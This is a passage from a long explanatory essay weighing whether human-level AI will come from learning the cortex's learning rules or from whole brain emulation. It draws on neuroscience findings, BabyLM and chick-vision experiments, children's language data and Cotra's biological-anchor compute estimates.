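The evidence from early brain damage is the most evenly divided. Newport and colleagues (2022) studied young people who had had a stroke in the left hemisphere around the time of birth. Most people process sentences mainly on the left, but these young people did so on the right, in the mirror image of the usual areas, and their language was good. But Farah and colleagues (2000) described a boy who had brain damage from meningitis at one day old and, at 16, still had not learned to recognise faces normally. His damage was on both sides, so he may have had no region left with suitable connections, though if the cortex were entirely general, another part of it should have been able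 to learn the task.

Buiatti and colleagues (2019) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of newborns one to four days old. Face-like patterns produced a stronger response than the same patterns upside down, and the response apparently came from the cortex. It could be a sign of an innate cortical mechanism, but signals from the superior colliculus or learning in the first few days might also explain it.

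The consistent location of specialised areas supports neither view in particular, since even the area for reading has one.

On balance, the findings suggest that the cortex learns most of its content by broadly similar rules, with large-scale wiring that makes some regions much better suited to some tasks. They don't show that the rules are compact. Byrnes argues that they must be, because people invented quantum mechanics, for which evolution could not have prepared them. He reasons that a learner can get that far only by exploiting very general regularities, such as the fact that things are often made of other things. But people also had language, mathematics and centuries of teaching, and an untidy collection of mechanisms might have been enough to start developing these.

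Jacob Cannell argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that the two views imply different routes to AI. In his view, an engineer who finds the general algorithm can leave the rest to training, whereas if Pinker is right, there may be hundreds of mechanisms to find. Byrnes's account puts the number somewhere in between. *Two subsystems* suggests that a machine would need an innate drive for curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and speech, but could do without hunger, disgust or a fear of spiders. Byrnes thinks most social instincts are also unnecessary for intelligence, and mentions highly capable sociopaths who seem to lack some of them.

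### What AI has taken from neuroscience

Supporters of the learning route can point to several AI methods that have counterparts in the brain, but engineers did not copy all of these methods from the brain.

| Method | Contribution of brain research | Contribution from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, for images | The layout, from recordings in the visual cortex of cats | Training by backpropagation |
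| Temporal-difference learning | Psychologists' studies of conditioning; the match with dopamine came later | The algorithm |
| Experience replay, in which a program relearns from stored events | A parallel with the hippocampus, which replays past activity | An engineering version from the early 1990s |
| Backpropagation | The general idea of a network of neurons | Calculus and control theory |
| Transformers, the basis of language models | Very little | Research on machine translation |

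The clearest success is the convolutional network. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in cats that responded to edges at a particular place and angle, and others that responded to the same edge anywhere within a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers modeled on these two kinds of neuron. Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks with backpropagation, and in 2012 such a network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. DiCarlo therefore had good grounds for crediting neuroscience with a part in the breakthrough in his 2018 *Wired* essay, which MIT republished.

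DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games combined a convolutional network with temporal-difference learning and experience replay. Asterisk calls it perhaps the high point of optimism about AI modelled on the brain. By about 2020, many researchers had concluded that simple general methods with more data and computing power worked better than ideas borrowed from biology. Neuroscience has made smaller contributions since. In 2020, for example, Joel Dapello and colleagues added a model of the brain's first visual area to the front of an ordinary image network, which made the network harder to fool with slightly altered pictures.

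Brain research has helped AI most with architecture and little with the learning rule, which is also the part neuroscientists understand least. Marblestone expects it to contribute objectives next, because AI researchers have already largely mastered their own architectures and learning rules. This is a reasoned guess, and no leading AI system yet depends on a training signal taken from the hypothalamus.

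Byrnes refuses to predict how long it will take to work out the cortex's learning rules well enough for human-level AI. He does not rule out five years or a hundred. Marblestone thinks testing the theory of Thought Assessors properly would require large brain-mapping projects and several years of work after that. He wants researchers to map a whole mouse brain first, so discovering how the brain learns may need some of the same scans as emulation.

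## Can a brain be copied without being understood?

Emulating a brain does not require knowing how intelligence works. But an emulation that can learn needs accurate rules for how synapses and cells change with experience, and neuroscientists do not have those rules yet. People disagree about whether anyone could find and check them without learning enough to build brain-like AI first.

### Running a program without reading it

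Suppose someone has a compiled program that factorises large numbers but doesn't have its source code. To run it on a different kind of computer, she needs an emulator that reproduces what the original processor does with each instruction. She doesn't need to know anything about factorisation, and working out the algorithm from the compiled program would be much harder than running it.

Sandberg and Bostrom likewise distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. They think researchers could learn everything about the brain's parts and their interactions without discovering how these produce intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar case in *The Age of Em* (2016). The argument is strongest if brains contain relatively few kinds of part, repeated many times. Researchers could then study each kind once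 and rely on the scan to capture the complicated things a person has learned.

One weakness of the comparison is that engineers designed the processor and wrote a manual for it, while nobody has a manual for neurons. A programmer emulating an undocumented processor would have to guess what some instructions do, run programs and look for mistakes, which she could recognise only if she knew what the programs ought to do.

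### The objection from missing parts

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, took part in the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he complained that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with the brain's structure. It did not address system identification, working out what an unknown system does from its inputs and outputs.

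In a later podcast interview, Koene called the idea of copying without understanding "a bit naïve". It assumes that researchers collect the right data, choose the right model, and correctly convert the data into settings for it, all of which needs testing. To test a model of a hippocampus, he said, they would have to know a good deal about how human hippocampi work, but they would not have to understand what is special about one person's, because the scan would supply that.

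Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, lists mechanisms that a copier could easily miss. Through one of them, an animal learns to avoid a new food if it feels sick a few hours after trying it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely reason for this timing in the insular cortex. A new taste sets off two molecular changes there after 15 to 30 minutes. One lasts until about three hours after the taste, and the other until about eight. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds could not make sense of recordings from these cells.

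Another example is the release of milk during breastfeeding. Every few minutes, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus fires together and sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. The pulses are easy to describe, but researchers took decades to build a model in which they arise from the properties of individual neurons. In the 2008 model that succeeded, chemicals are released by dendrites, the parts of a neuron that normally receive signals. The work took this long even though these neurons were unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce.

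Byrnes concludes that people who don't know what a circuit is for won't be able to fix a model of it, because they will see that the model is wrong but not which of its many omissions matter. He would rather work out what each circuit contributes, then replace its biological details with something simpler that does the same job. He also expects that anyone who understood the brain this well could build brain-like AI before an emulation was ready.

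His examples are good evidence that a connectome and standard model neurons are not enough to emulate a brain, but weaker evidence that emulating one requires understanding intelligence. For example, a program could include the chemical trace that a taste leaves in cells for several hours without any theory of learning.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Much of the disagreement comes from using "understanding" for several different things. The table separates them.

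| Knowledge | Copy with fixed synapses | Copy that can learn | Brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How each type of neuron responds to its inputs | Needed | Needed | A rough equivalent may do |
| How synapses and cells change with experience | Not needed | Needed | The general form may do |
| How these changes make the whole network more capable | Not needed | Useful for testing, but not strictly needed | Needed, at least in outline |

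David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, argues that a brain emulator could ignore most of what is inside a cell and concentrate on membranes and synapses. He makes this argument in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of his proposal to produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. People react quickly, so their neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across the gap at a synapse but not much further. Any other signalling must be electrical, and voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes.

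Even this shorter list includes things that a connectome lacks. Proteins in the membrane control its electrical behaviour, and Dalrymple thinks there are at least dozens of importantly different kinds. He was about 70% confident that measuring them would be an obstacle, and about 30% confident that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be one.

His argument is persuasive for a quick reply to a question, but it doesn't cover learning, which can take hours and involve changes in which genes a cell uses, as in the taste experiment. Lisa Thiergart, another participant, pointed out that glia also affect plasticity.

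### What could a copy with fixed synapses do?

A copy with fixed synapses could perhaps recognise its family, recall its childhood and hold a short conversation. People keep a sentence in mind partly through continuing neural activity and partly through changes at synapses that last for seconds or less. The copy could include these brief changes while its synapses stayed otherwise fixed, but it would have no record of the conversation once the changes and activity faded.

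The patient Henry Molaison offers a rough comparison with a brain copy whose synapses are all fixed. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could talk sensibly and remembered much of his early life, but he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. He could still improve at some skills with practice, such as tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror. The copy could not improve even at those. It might answer questions from existing expertise, but it could not spend weeks mastering an unfamiliar problem, so it would not be a human-level AI in the full sense.

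Adding plasticity makes the copy much harder to get right, because small errors can accumulate. Suppose a faulty rule makes a group of synapses 0.1% stronger each day than it should. After a day, the error would be too small to notice. After a year the synapses would be

1.001³⁶⁵ ≈ 1.44

times their proper strength, and after ten years about 38 times. Real neurons have mechanisms that keep their overall activity within limits, and an emulation would need those too. They might prevent runaway activity without preserving the right memories. A copy could therefore pass a day of tests and still turn into a different person within a few years.

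Drugs show that learning is sensitive to molecular details. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can leave someone awake and talking but unable to remember the conversation later. Slightly wrong plasticity rules might similarly leave an emulation coherent but change what it learns. That could be a failure for someone who wants to preserve a particular mind, but someone who wants human-level AI might accept it if the copy still learned well.

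### Finding a mistake without a theory

Testing an emulation doesn't always require a theory of the brain, because researchers can compare the model with recordings. Shiu and colleagues found several errors in their fly model by checking which neurons affect feeding in live flies. Participants in the discussion of Dalrymple's plan suggested a similar test with organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells. Researchers could record every neuron in a thin organoid, scan the tissue, build a model from the scan and see whether it reproduces the recording. However, an organoid has no behaviour or memories to check.

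Working out what caused a mismatch is harder. If a model might or might not need each of 40 mechanisms, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations to try on the whole brain. If researchers can test each mechanism separately, they need only 40 experiments. Koene recommends dividing the problem this way, by breaking tissue into small subsystems, measuring what goes in and out of each, and checking that the reassembled pieces behave like the original.

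Copying a brain by modelling the inputs and outputs of its parts would shift most of the work from understanding the brain to understanding those parts. Researchers would still have to decide which signals count as inputs and outputs, and a test that missed a chemical signal would be invalid. Brains are also probably chaotic, so even an excellent model will soon stop matching a recording spike for spike. Researchers then have to judge which differences matter. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works on brain mapping at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

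One participant in the discussion of Dalrymple's plan also worried about endlessly adjusting parameters. A good fit can hide that the model is missing something. Knowing something about what a circuit does helps, because it suggests new situations in which a wrong model should fail.

### Would brain-like AI come first?

Plasticity rules that a brain-emulation team has recorded but doesn't understand might be enough for someone else to build brain-like AI. A laboratory might measure how every type of synapse changes and put the results into a huge program that nobody can explain. To emulate a particular person, it would still need a detailed scan of that person's brain. Another group could instead generate a typical infant brain from statistics, run the same program on it and start teaching it. That group would need roughly correct innate circuits, including those that produce rewards, but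 no particular person's memories.

Brain-like AI also tolerates more mistakes. Its builders can replace a poorly understood part with an engineered one, as long as the whole still learns. In an emulation, a replacement part has to work with connections that a real brain formed over decades using the original part.

Supporters of copying can reply that scanning might improve fast enough to overtake theory. Adam Marblestone told Patel that the cost of sequencing a genome fell about a million-fold in the ten years after the first one, because laboratories found a way to read many DNA fragments in parallel. He hopes optical microscopes will bring a similar fall in the cost of connectomes. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, had estimated that a first mouse connectome would cost several billion dollars, and E11 Bio and others are trying to reduce this to the low tens of millions. Marblestone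 reckons that a human brain would cost billions even then.

A sudden fall in scanning costs would greatly help emulation, but it would not supply the plasticity rules. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that there will be no single jump from almost no data to a complete emulation, because some brain regions, molecules and timescales are much harder to measure than others. Researchers could emulate parts of the brain long before the whole.

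Emulation would have the best chance of reaching human-level AI first if a human brain were scanned before anyone worked out the plasticity rules. An emulator could then apply the rules as soon as they were known. But the scan would have to include whatever molecular details the rules required, and it is hard to know which details to record without knowing the rules.

Byrnes's view also depends on how messy the brain is. He suspects that it has about as many odd low-level components as functional circuits, so studying the components instead of the circuits saves little work. He estimates that there are at most hundreds or low thousands of circuits, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must also build the rest of the body. The gene count is a loose guide, since one gene can serve many circuits. If the number of circuits is far higher, copying looks better. Otherwise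 brain-like AI has the advantage, since it needs less of the same knowledge and no scan of an individual.

### Letting machine learning fill the gaps

Another reply is that a computer could find the missing rules from data, without anyone understanding them. Koene's favourite example is Theodore Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus. Berger's team described the relation between incoming and outgoing spikes with a Volterra series. For one input x and one output y, it begins

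y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(τ) x(t − τ) + Σ k₂(τ₁, τ₂) x(t − τ₁) x(t − τ₂) + …

The number k₁(τ) is the effect of a spike that arrived τ milliseconds ago, and k₂(τ₁, τ₂) is the extra effect of two spikes together. Researchers estimate both from recordings, without needing to know what the circuit is for.

The method becomes unmanageable if the system has a long memory. With time steps of 10 milliseconds, one second of history requires 100 values of k₁ and 5,050 of k₂. Five hours, about the delay in the taste experiment, requires 1.8 million values of k₁ and about 1.6 trillion of k₂, all for a single input. Modellers can reduce these numbers by using smooth curves, but they first have to suspect that something that happened five hours earlier matters. Learning also changes the values, so an emulation would need a second model of how they change.

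A bolder proposal would skip most of the biology. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists it as "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", and a workshop participant described the approach in a comment on Byrnes's essay. Engineers would film mice in a laboratory full of sensors and train an artificial network to make a virtual mouse behave like the real ones. They would then train a second network to predict the first one's connection strengths from a scan of the real mouse's brain. For a new mouse, they could combine its scan with whatever recordings they had.

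This plan needs the scan because filmed behaviour provides no information about memories that an animal never uses during filming. But each mouse provides only one pairing of a scan with a trained network. If the second network needed a thousand pairings, the scans would cost $10 billion to $30 billion, even at $10 million to $30 million each. It might need fewer if it could learn from small brain regions separately. For people, the second network would also need long recordings of behaviour from many individuals whose brains were later scanned.

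*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* makes the more basic objection that training finds any rule that works, which is much easier than finding the one humans use. The result could behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge as its non-human learning rules took effect. It could still be a capable AI, but it would be partly a simulation. Machine learning can replace human insight in emulation only where recordings show how neurons themselves change, and researchers lack those recordings.

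### What a connectome could reveal about learning

Marblestone thinks connectomes would help researchers discover learning principles, so the two routes would support each other. Patel objected that people can already see every connection strength in a language model and still can't explain why the model is intelligent. Marblestone replied that the model's architecture, learning rule, objective and training data explain how it became intelligent. He wants the same kind of description of the brain. It would not have to explain how a particular set of neurons represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

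On this view, a connectome is a large set of constraints on theories. It could show, for example, whether the frontal cortex connects to hearing areas the same way it connects to visual areas, or how many separate dopamine signals reach a region. Neuroscientists can answer these questions one experiment at a time, but a complete map would answer many at once.

A single scan would leave important questions open, such as whether the brain learns by backpropagation or feedback alignment. Before learning, the two would look different, because only backpropagation requires the feedback connections to match the forward ones. But feedback alignment brings the two sets of connections closer together as a network trains, so in an adult brain both methods would produce a similar correlation between them. To tell the methods apart, researchers would need scans of animals at different ages, or recordings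 made during learning.

Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem may be more informative, because much of the wiring there is probably innate. Marblestone would like to map a whole mouse brain, the human hypothalamus and brainstem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. Differences between the maps could help identify the circuits behind those instincts. He estimates that real progress would cost hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

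Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that a working emulation could become a research tool. Researchers could change one synapse, rerun the same simulated day and compare the results, which is impossible in a living animal. They might therefore come to understand a brain after copying it, at least if the brain is small.

### Training AI to imitate brain activity

The writer Gwern Branwen describes an approach between the two routes in *WBE and DRL*, and credits the idea to an online commentator called starspawn0. Engineers would train an ordinary artificial network, using brain recordings as an additional guide. The aim is to capture what human brains have in common without copying any one brain.

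In the simplest version, a network learning to recognise animals has to minimise

L = L_label + λ L_brain.

L_label measures how often the network misidentifies the animal in a picture, and L_brain measures how badly it predicts the brain activity of someone looking at the same picture. The number λ sets how much L_brain counts. Unlike the label "cat", a recording contains information about how a brain represents cats and which other things it treats as similar. The network needs no recordings after training.

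Several experiments have found that training on brain data can improve AI models. Fong and colleagues (2017) used functional MRI recordings to decide how much weight an image classifier should give each training picture. Accuracy rose considerably for an older type of classifier and less for one that already used features from a convolutional network. Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify images and to predict activity in a monkey's visual cortex at the same time. This made the network better at classifying distorted images, although it had not seen such distortions in training. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2025) adjusted speech models to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories, and the models improved at tasks that depend on meaning.

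The networks still learned by backpropagation. The recordings influenced what the networks represented but not the rule for changing their connections, so these gains do not show that the networks had acquired the brain's way of learning. Safarani and colleagues' network was also often only about as robust as one trained on distorted images, which are far easier to obtain than monkey brain recordings.

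In an online exchange about this approach, Byrnes argued that if artificial networks can reach human-level AI at all, developers will train them on the vast supply of online video instead of scarce, expensive brain recordings. If such networks are the wrong kind of algorithm, he argued, training them to predict brain recordings as well won't fix them. The second claim is weaker, because recordings might also help engineers choose a better architecture, as Gwern suggests. But Gwern largely concedes the first, and suspects that a simpler method with much more ordinary data would usually do better. Marblestone calls the shortage of recordings a technological accident, and says developers would already be training AI on brain signals if every iPhone were also a brain scanner.

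## What does AI trained on data, with no brain copied, show about the two routes?

People who doubt that AI needs neuroscience often point to aeroplanes. Aeroplanes have no feathers and don't flap their wings, yet they fly faster and higher than any bird. An intelligent machine might likewise work on different principles from a brain. Human-level AI would then require neither copying a brain nor discovering how it learns.

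Zador replied to this argument in 2019. He wrote that an aeroplane can't dive into water to catch a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He argued that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine built on the brain's design principles could match them. AI has since changed enough to test his reply.

### Zador's claims seven years later

Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that no machine could build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher. He doubted that larger versions of the same methods would produce these abilities. He suggested aiming for the intelligence of a mouse first, because the step from mouse to human might be small.

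His claim about language and reasoning no longer holds. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

Another test, ARC-AGI-3, measures something closer to common sense. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. With software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the score was 99.9%.

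AI therefore reached advanced mathematics before the physical skills of a mouse, the reverse of the order Zador recommended. Moravec had given a reason to expect this result in a passage that Zador quotes. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement but very little time on abstract thought, so abstract thought may be easier to engineer.

Zador's claim about physical skill has held up better. No robot is known to match a mouse's ability to find food, shelter and safety in a place it has never seen. But his dishwasher example is out of date, because in September 2025 the robotics company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot loading a dishwasher. The video does not show how often the robot fails or how well it works in an unfamiliar kitchen.

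It is harder to judge whether scaling alone was enough. Developers made their models much larger but also added new kinds of training, such as rewarding a model for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Learning from reward has roots in research on animals, so the study of brains and behaviour contributed something, but the developers did not have to find out how the cortex learns.

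Zador's argument is weakest where he concludes that a machine matching human abilities would have to share the brain's design. Language models match many human abilities closely because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Aeroplane designers had no comparable way to absorb a bird's skills from its past behaviour. The similarity can therefore come from the training data, even if the model's mechanism is quite different from the brain's. Zador could answer that artificial networks are already brain-like in outline. They are, but this makes his claim much weaker, because engineers have had that much of the design for decades.

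Two weaknesses of current AI still favour him: open-ended work and lasting learning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. As for lasting learning, developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it. Like a brain copy with fixed synapses, the model can then use what a user tells it only while that information is in its context or in notes it can reread.

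### How much language does a child need?

Zador's main complaint in 2019 was that artificial networks needed far too many labelled examples. He mentioned a system that learned to answer questions about pictures from over ten million answered questions. A child would have to ask a question every two seconds or so, all day, for a year to get as many answers. Language models learn by predicting the next word, so they need few labels, but they still need a huge amount of text.

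Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, put the number of words a child has heard by age five at about 50 million. By then, several studies suggest, children process grammar much as adults do. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 12 trillion words:

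12 × 10¹² / (50 × 10⁶) = 240,000.

A child hearing ten million words a year would need over a million years to hear as many words as the model was trained on. This comparison exaggerates the gap in one way, because the model also learned law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages, which five-year-olds don't know. A fairer test is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and measure how much grammar it learns.

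Every year since 2023, entrants in the BabyLM Challenge have trained language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%. Individual people agree with the expected answers nearly 90% of the time.

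Bazin and colleagues compared the leading entries and related studies. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. That is close to the human figure, but less impressive given how the model was trained. It saw its text several times, only about a tenth of that text was speech directed at children, and a third came from a collection written by a larger language model.

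The models did much worse on the constructions at the centre of Chomsky's argument. Networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not reliably follow the rule for questions such as "Is the man who is tall happy?" In another study, models barely beat chance at forming questions, whether trained on 10 million or 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these experiments have not refuted the case for innate grammar, but haven't proved it either, since a different general-purpose learner might succeed.

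One type of model did equally well on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of speech to children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children. The evidence is suggestive, but researchers disagree about how much children depend on speech directed at them.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest round with published results, in which the organisers for the first time limited models to ten passes through the text. A model in the 100-million-word text category could still read a billion words, 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. No entry in that category beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained for comparison. Some models did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters,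 but all of them fell short of people on a broader test of language understanding.

New training objectives and architectures produced the best entries, while presenting easier text first, as parents tend to do, gave no consistent benefit. This fits the idea that learning principles matter more than the details of a child's upbringing. But the successful changes mostly came from engineering. For example, one winning entry trained a model to restore text with many words missing, a method related to those used in image generators.

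The organisers also noticed that models of this size could not reliably learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. Large language models can, but only after a great deal of slow learning. Earlier research found that the necessary circuits develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is roughly 40 to 75 times as many words as a child has heard by age five. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces a fourth round, which will include Dutch and Chinese as well as English.

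### One child's view of the world

Children also see and touch the things people talk about. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a network could learn from what one child saw and heard. An Australian boy wore a head-mounted camera for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The usable video ran to 61 hours, about 1% of his waking hours over that period, and contained about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

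The network converts each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists more similar when a frame and an utterance occurred together, and less similar when they didn't. The word "ball" therefore becomes associated with whatever tends to be in view when someone says it. In a test after training, the network had to choose which of four frames matched a word. Over 22 words it was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%.

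The network performed nearly as well as CLIP after training on about a ten-thousandth as many pairs of images and text, but the test was easier for it because the frames came from the same child's recordings. On pictures of unfamiliar objects against a white background, its accuracy over 64 words fell to 35%. The network also received transcripts, so it did not have to find the words in a stream of sound. The study shows that a simple association rule can learn the meanings of some common nouns from a small part of one childhood, but not that it could learn verbs, grammar or conversation.

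Vision also provides an argument that children are not especially efficient learners. Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second, the child has received

5.8 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes alone. Llama 3.1's training text comes to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, at four bytes per token. By this measure the child has had twice as much data as the model. Zador also accepts that a child's total sensory input is large, though he doubts that learning from it explains most of what animals can do.

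Counting raw bytes overstates what a child can learn, because one second of a nursery looks much like the next. Text has far more useful information per byte, since people mainly write down what they think is worth telling. Blind children also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't be what makes up for the small number of words children hear. LeCun's calculation is more convincing for physical common sense, such as knowing how a cup will fall, than for language.

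### Chicks in virtual chambers

A chick's visual experience is much easier to control than a child's. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University raises chicks in chambers where the only objects they see are on screens. The group trains artificial networks on views from a virtual copy of the chamber, so that the chicks and the networks learn from similar experience.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used results from 35 chicks hatched in darkness. For a week, each chick saw a single object on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see, so in the second week the screens showed this object from new angles alongside an unfamiliar one. The chicks usually spent more time with the familiar object, even from angles that made it look very different.

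The researchers moved a virtual camera around the simulated chamber and collected 10,000 images for each of the four versions of the experiment, and the networks learned from these images without labels. A simple classifier then used each network's output to tell the two objects apart from an angle the classifier had not seen. Five kinds of network scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where chance was 50%. Another network did as well as the chicks without using backpropagation across all its layers, and a brain probably has to learn without it too.

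Some of the ability came from the networks' architecture. The table shows results for two sizes of convolutional network.

| Network | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% | 28.8 points |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% | 4.2 points |

The deeper network started out better but gained less from experience, so built-in structure and learning can partly replace each other. A chick's success therefore does not show how much of each it used.

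Convolutional networks might have an unfair advantage, because their layout assumes that nearby parts of an image belong together. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) therefore tested transformers, which start without that assumption. After training on 80,000 simulated images, the transformers did as well as the chicks or better. At ten frames per second, 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of experience. But the transformers went through them 100 times, for a total of about nine days of experience, compared with the chicks' one week.

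These experiments are good evidence that a general-purpose network can learn to recognise an object from roughly a newborn animal's visual experience. However, they cover one narrow skill, and the classifier had help that the chicks lacked. In the main test, it learned from labelled pictures of both objects at 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. When the researchers gave the classifier only one range, the networks in the 2024 study still beat chance but scored lower. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes a stricter comparison, in which a machine controls its own movements and researchers compare its behaviour with the chick's.

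Later work by the group suggests why one object can be enough. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested whether transformers group objects by colour or by shape. Untrained transformers used colour, but after training on a virtual animal's views of a single rotating object, they grouped new objects by shape, as chicks do. This ability did not develop when the researchers restricted where the virtual animal could look or move. An animal that moves around sees the same object from thousands of positions, so it can learn a lot even in an apparently bare environment. For vision at least, the gap between animals and machines may be due as much to the kind of data as to the learning rule.

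### Does pretraining stand in for evolution or for childhood?

Evolution shaped the child's brain, while a language model starts with random weights, so comparing the child's 50 million words with the model's trillions leaves out what evolution contributed. Pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, might partly do for the model what evolution did for the child, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

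| Researcher | Counterpart of pretraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zador | Evolution and a lifetime together | A network starting at random has to learn what an animal inherits as well |
| Andrej Karpathy | Mainly evolution, with knowledge added | Pretraining produces a system that can then learn quickly |
| Richard Sutton | Neither | Animals learn from the results of their own actions |
| Byrnes | A lifetime | Programmers, not training, do the work of evolution |

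Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that adjusts the genome over generations, and learning as an inner loop that adjusts synapses within one life. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning". On this view, it is not surprising that the network needs so much data, because evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals.

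Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said a zebra can run within minutes of birth, which it cannot have learned by practice. Pretraining is a practical way to give a machine a comparable starting point. But he said it also fills the model with facts, which evolution does not do for an animal. He would like to separate the ability to think from the memorised facts.

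Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel in another 2025 interview that language models learn to imitate what people say, with no goal in the world and no way to find out whether their predictions about it were right. He doubts that animals or infants learn much through this kind of imitation. If he is right, pretraining doesn't do the work of either evolution or childhood learning, and more of it won't change that. His objection applies less well to recent systems, because developers also train them by rewarding success at tasks, although that training usually stops before release.

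Byrnes compares the genome to the source code of a learning program. Writing the program corresponds to evolution, and running it on data corresponds to an animal's lifetime. By this comparison, a model that needs 240,000 times as many words as a child has a worse learning program.

The size of the genome helps decide between these views. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times the capacity of the human genome. Evolution therefore cannot have given a child anything like the contents of a pretrained model, however many animals lived and died along the way. It could have provided a good learning procedure and some useful biases, which take up much less space. So Karpathy's comparison works for the ability to learn from a few examples, which pretraining also creates, but not for the model's knowledge.

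The brain's ability to learn from little data is still worth investigating. If a learning procedure that fits into less than a gigabyte lets a child learn grammar from 50 million words, an engineer who found it could train AI on far less data. The saving would matter more where data is scarce. Developers already have trillions of words of text, but much less data on how to handle objects or how a particular company does its work.

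### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used evolution and childhood to estimate how much computing power "transformative AI" would need. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), used the term for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Three of her estimates came directly from biology.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, and reaching adulthood takes 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, the total is

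10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Cotra then multiplied this by about 1,000, because she expected human engineers to be less efficient than nature.

The evolution anchor counts the computation in all the nervous systems that led to humans. Suppose 10²¹ small animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system doing 10⁴ operations per second, for a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is

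10²¹ × 10⁴ × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

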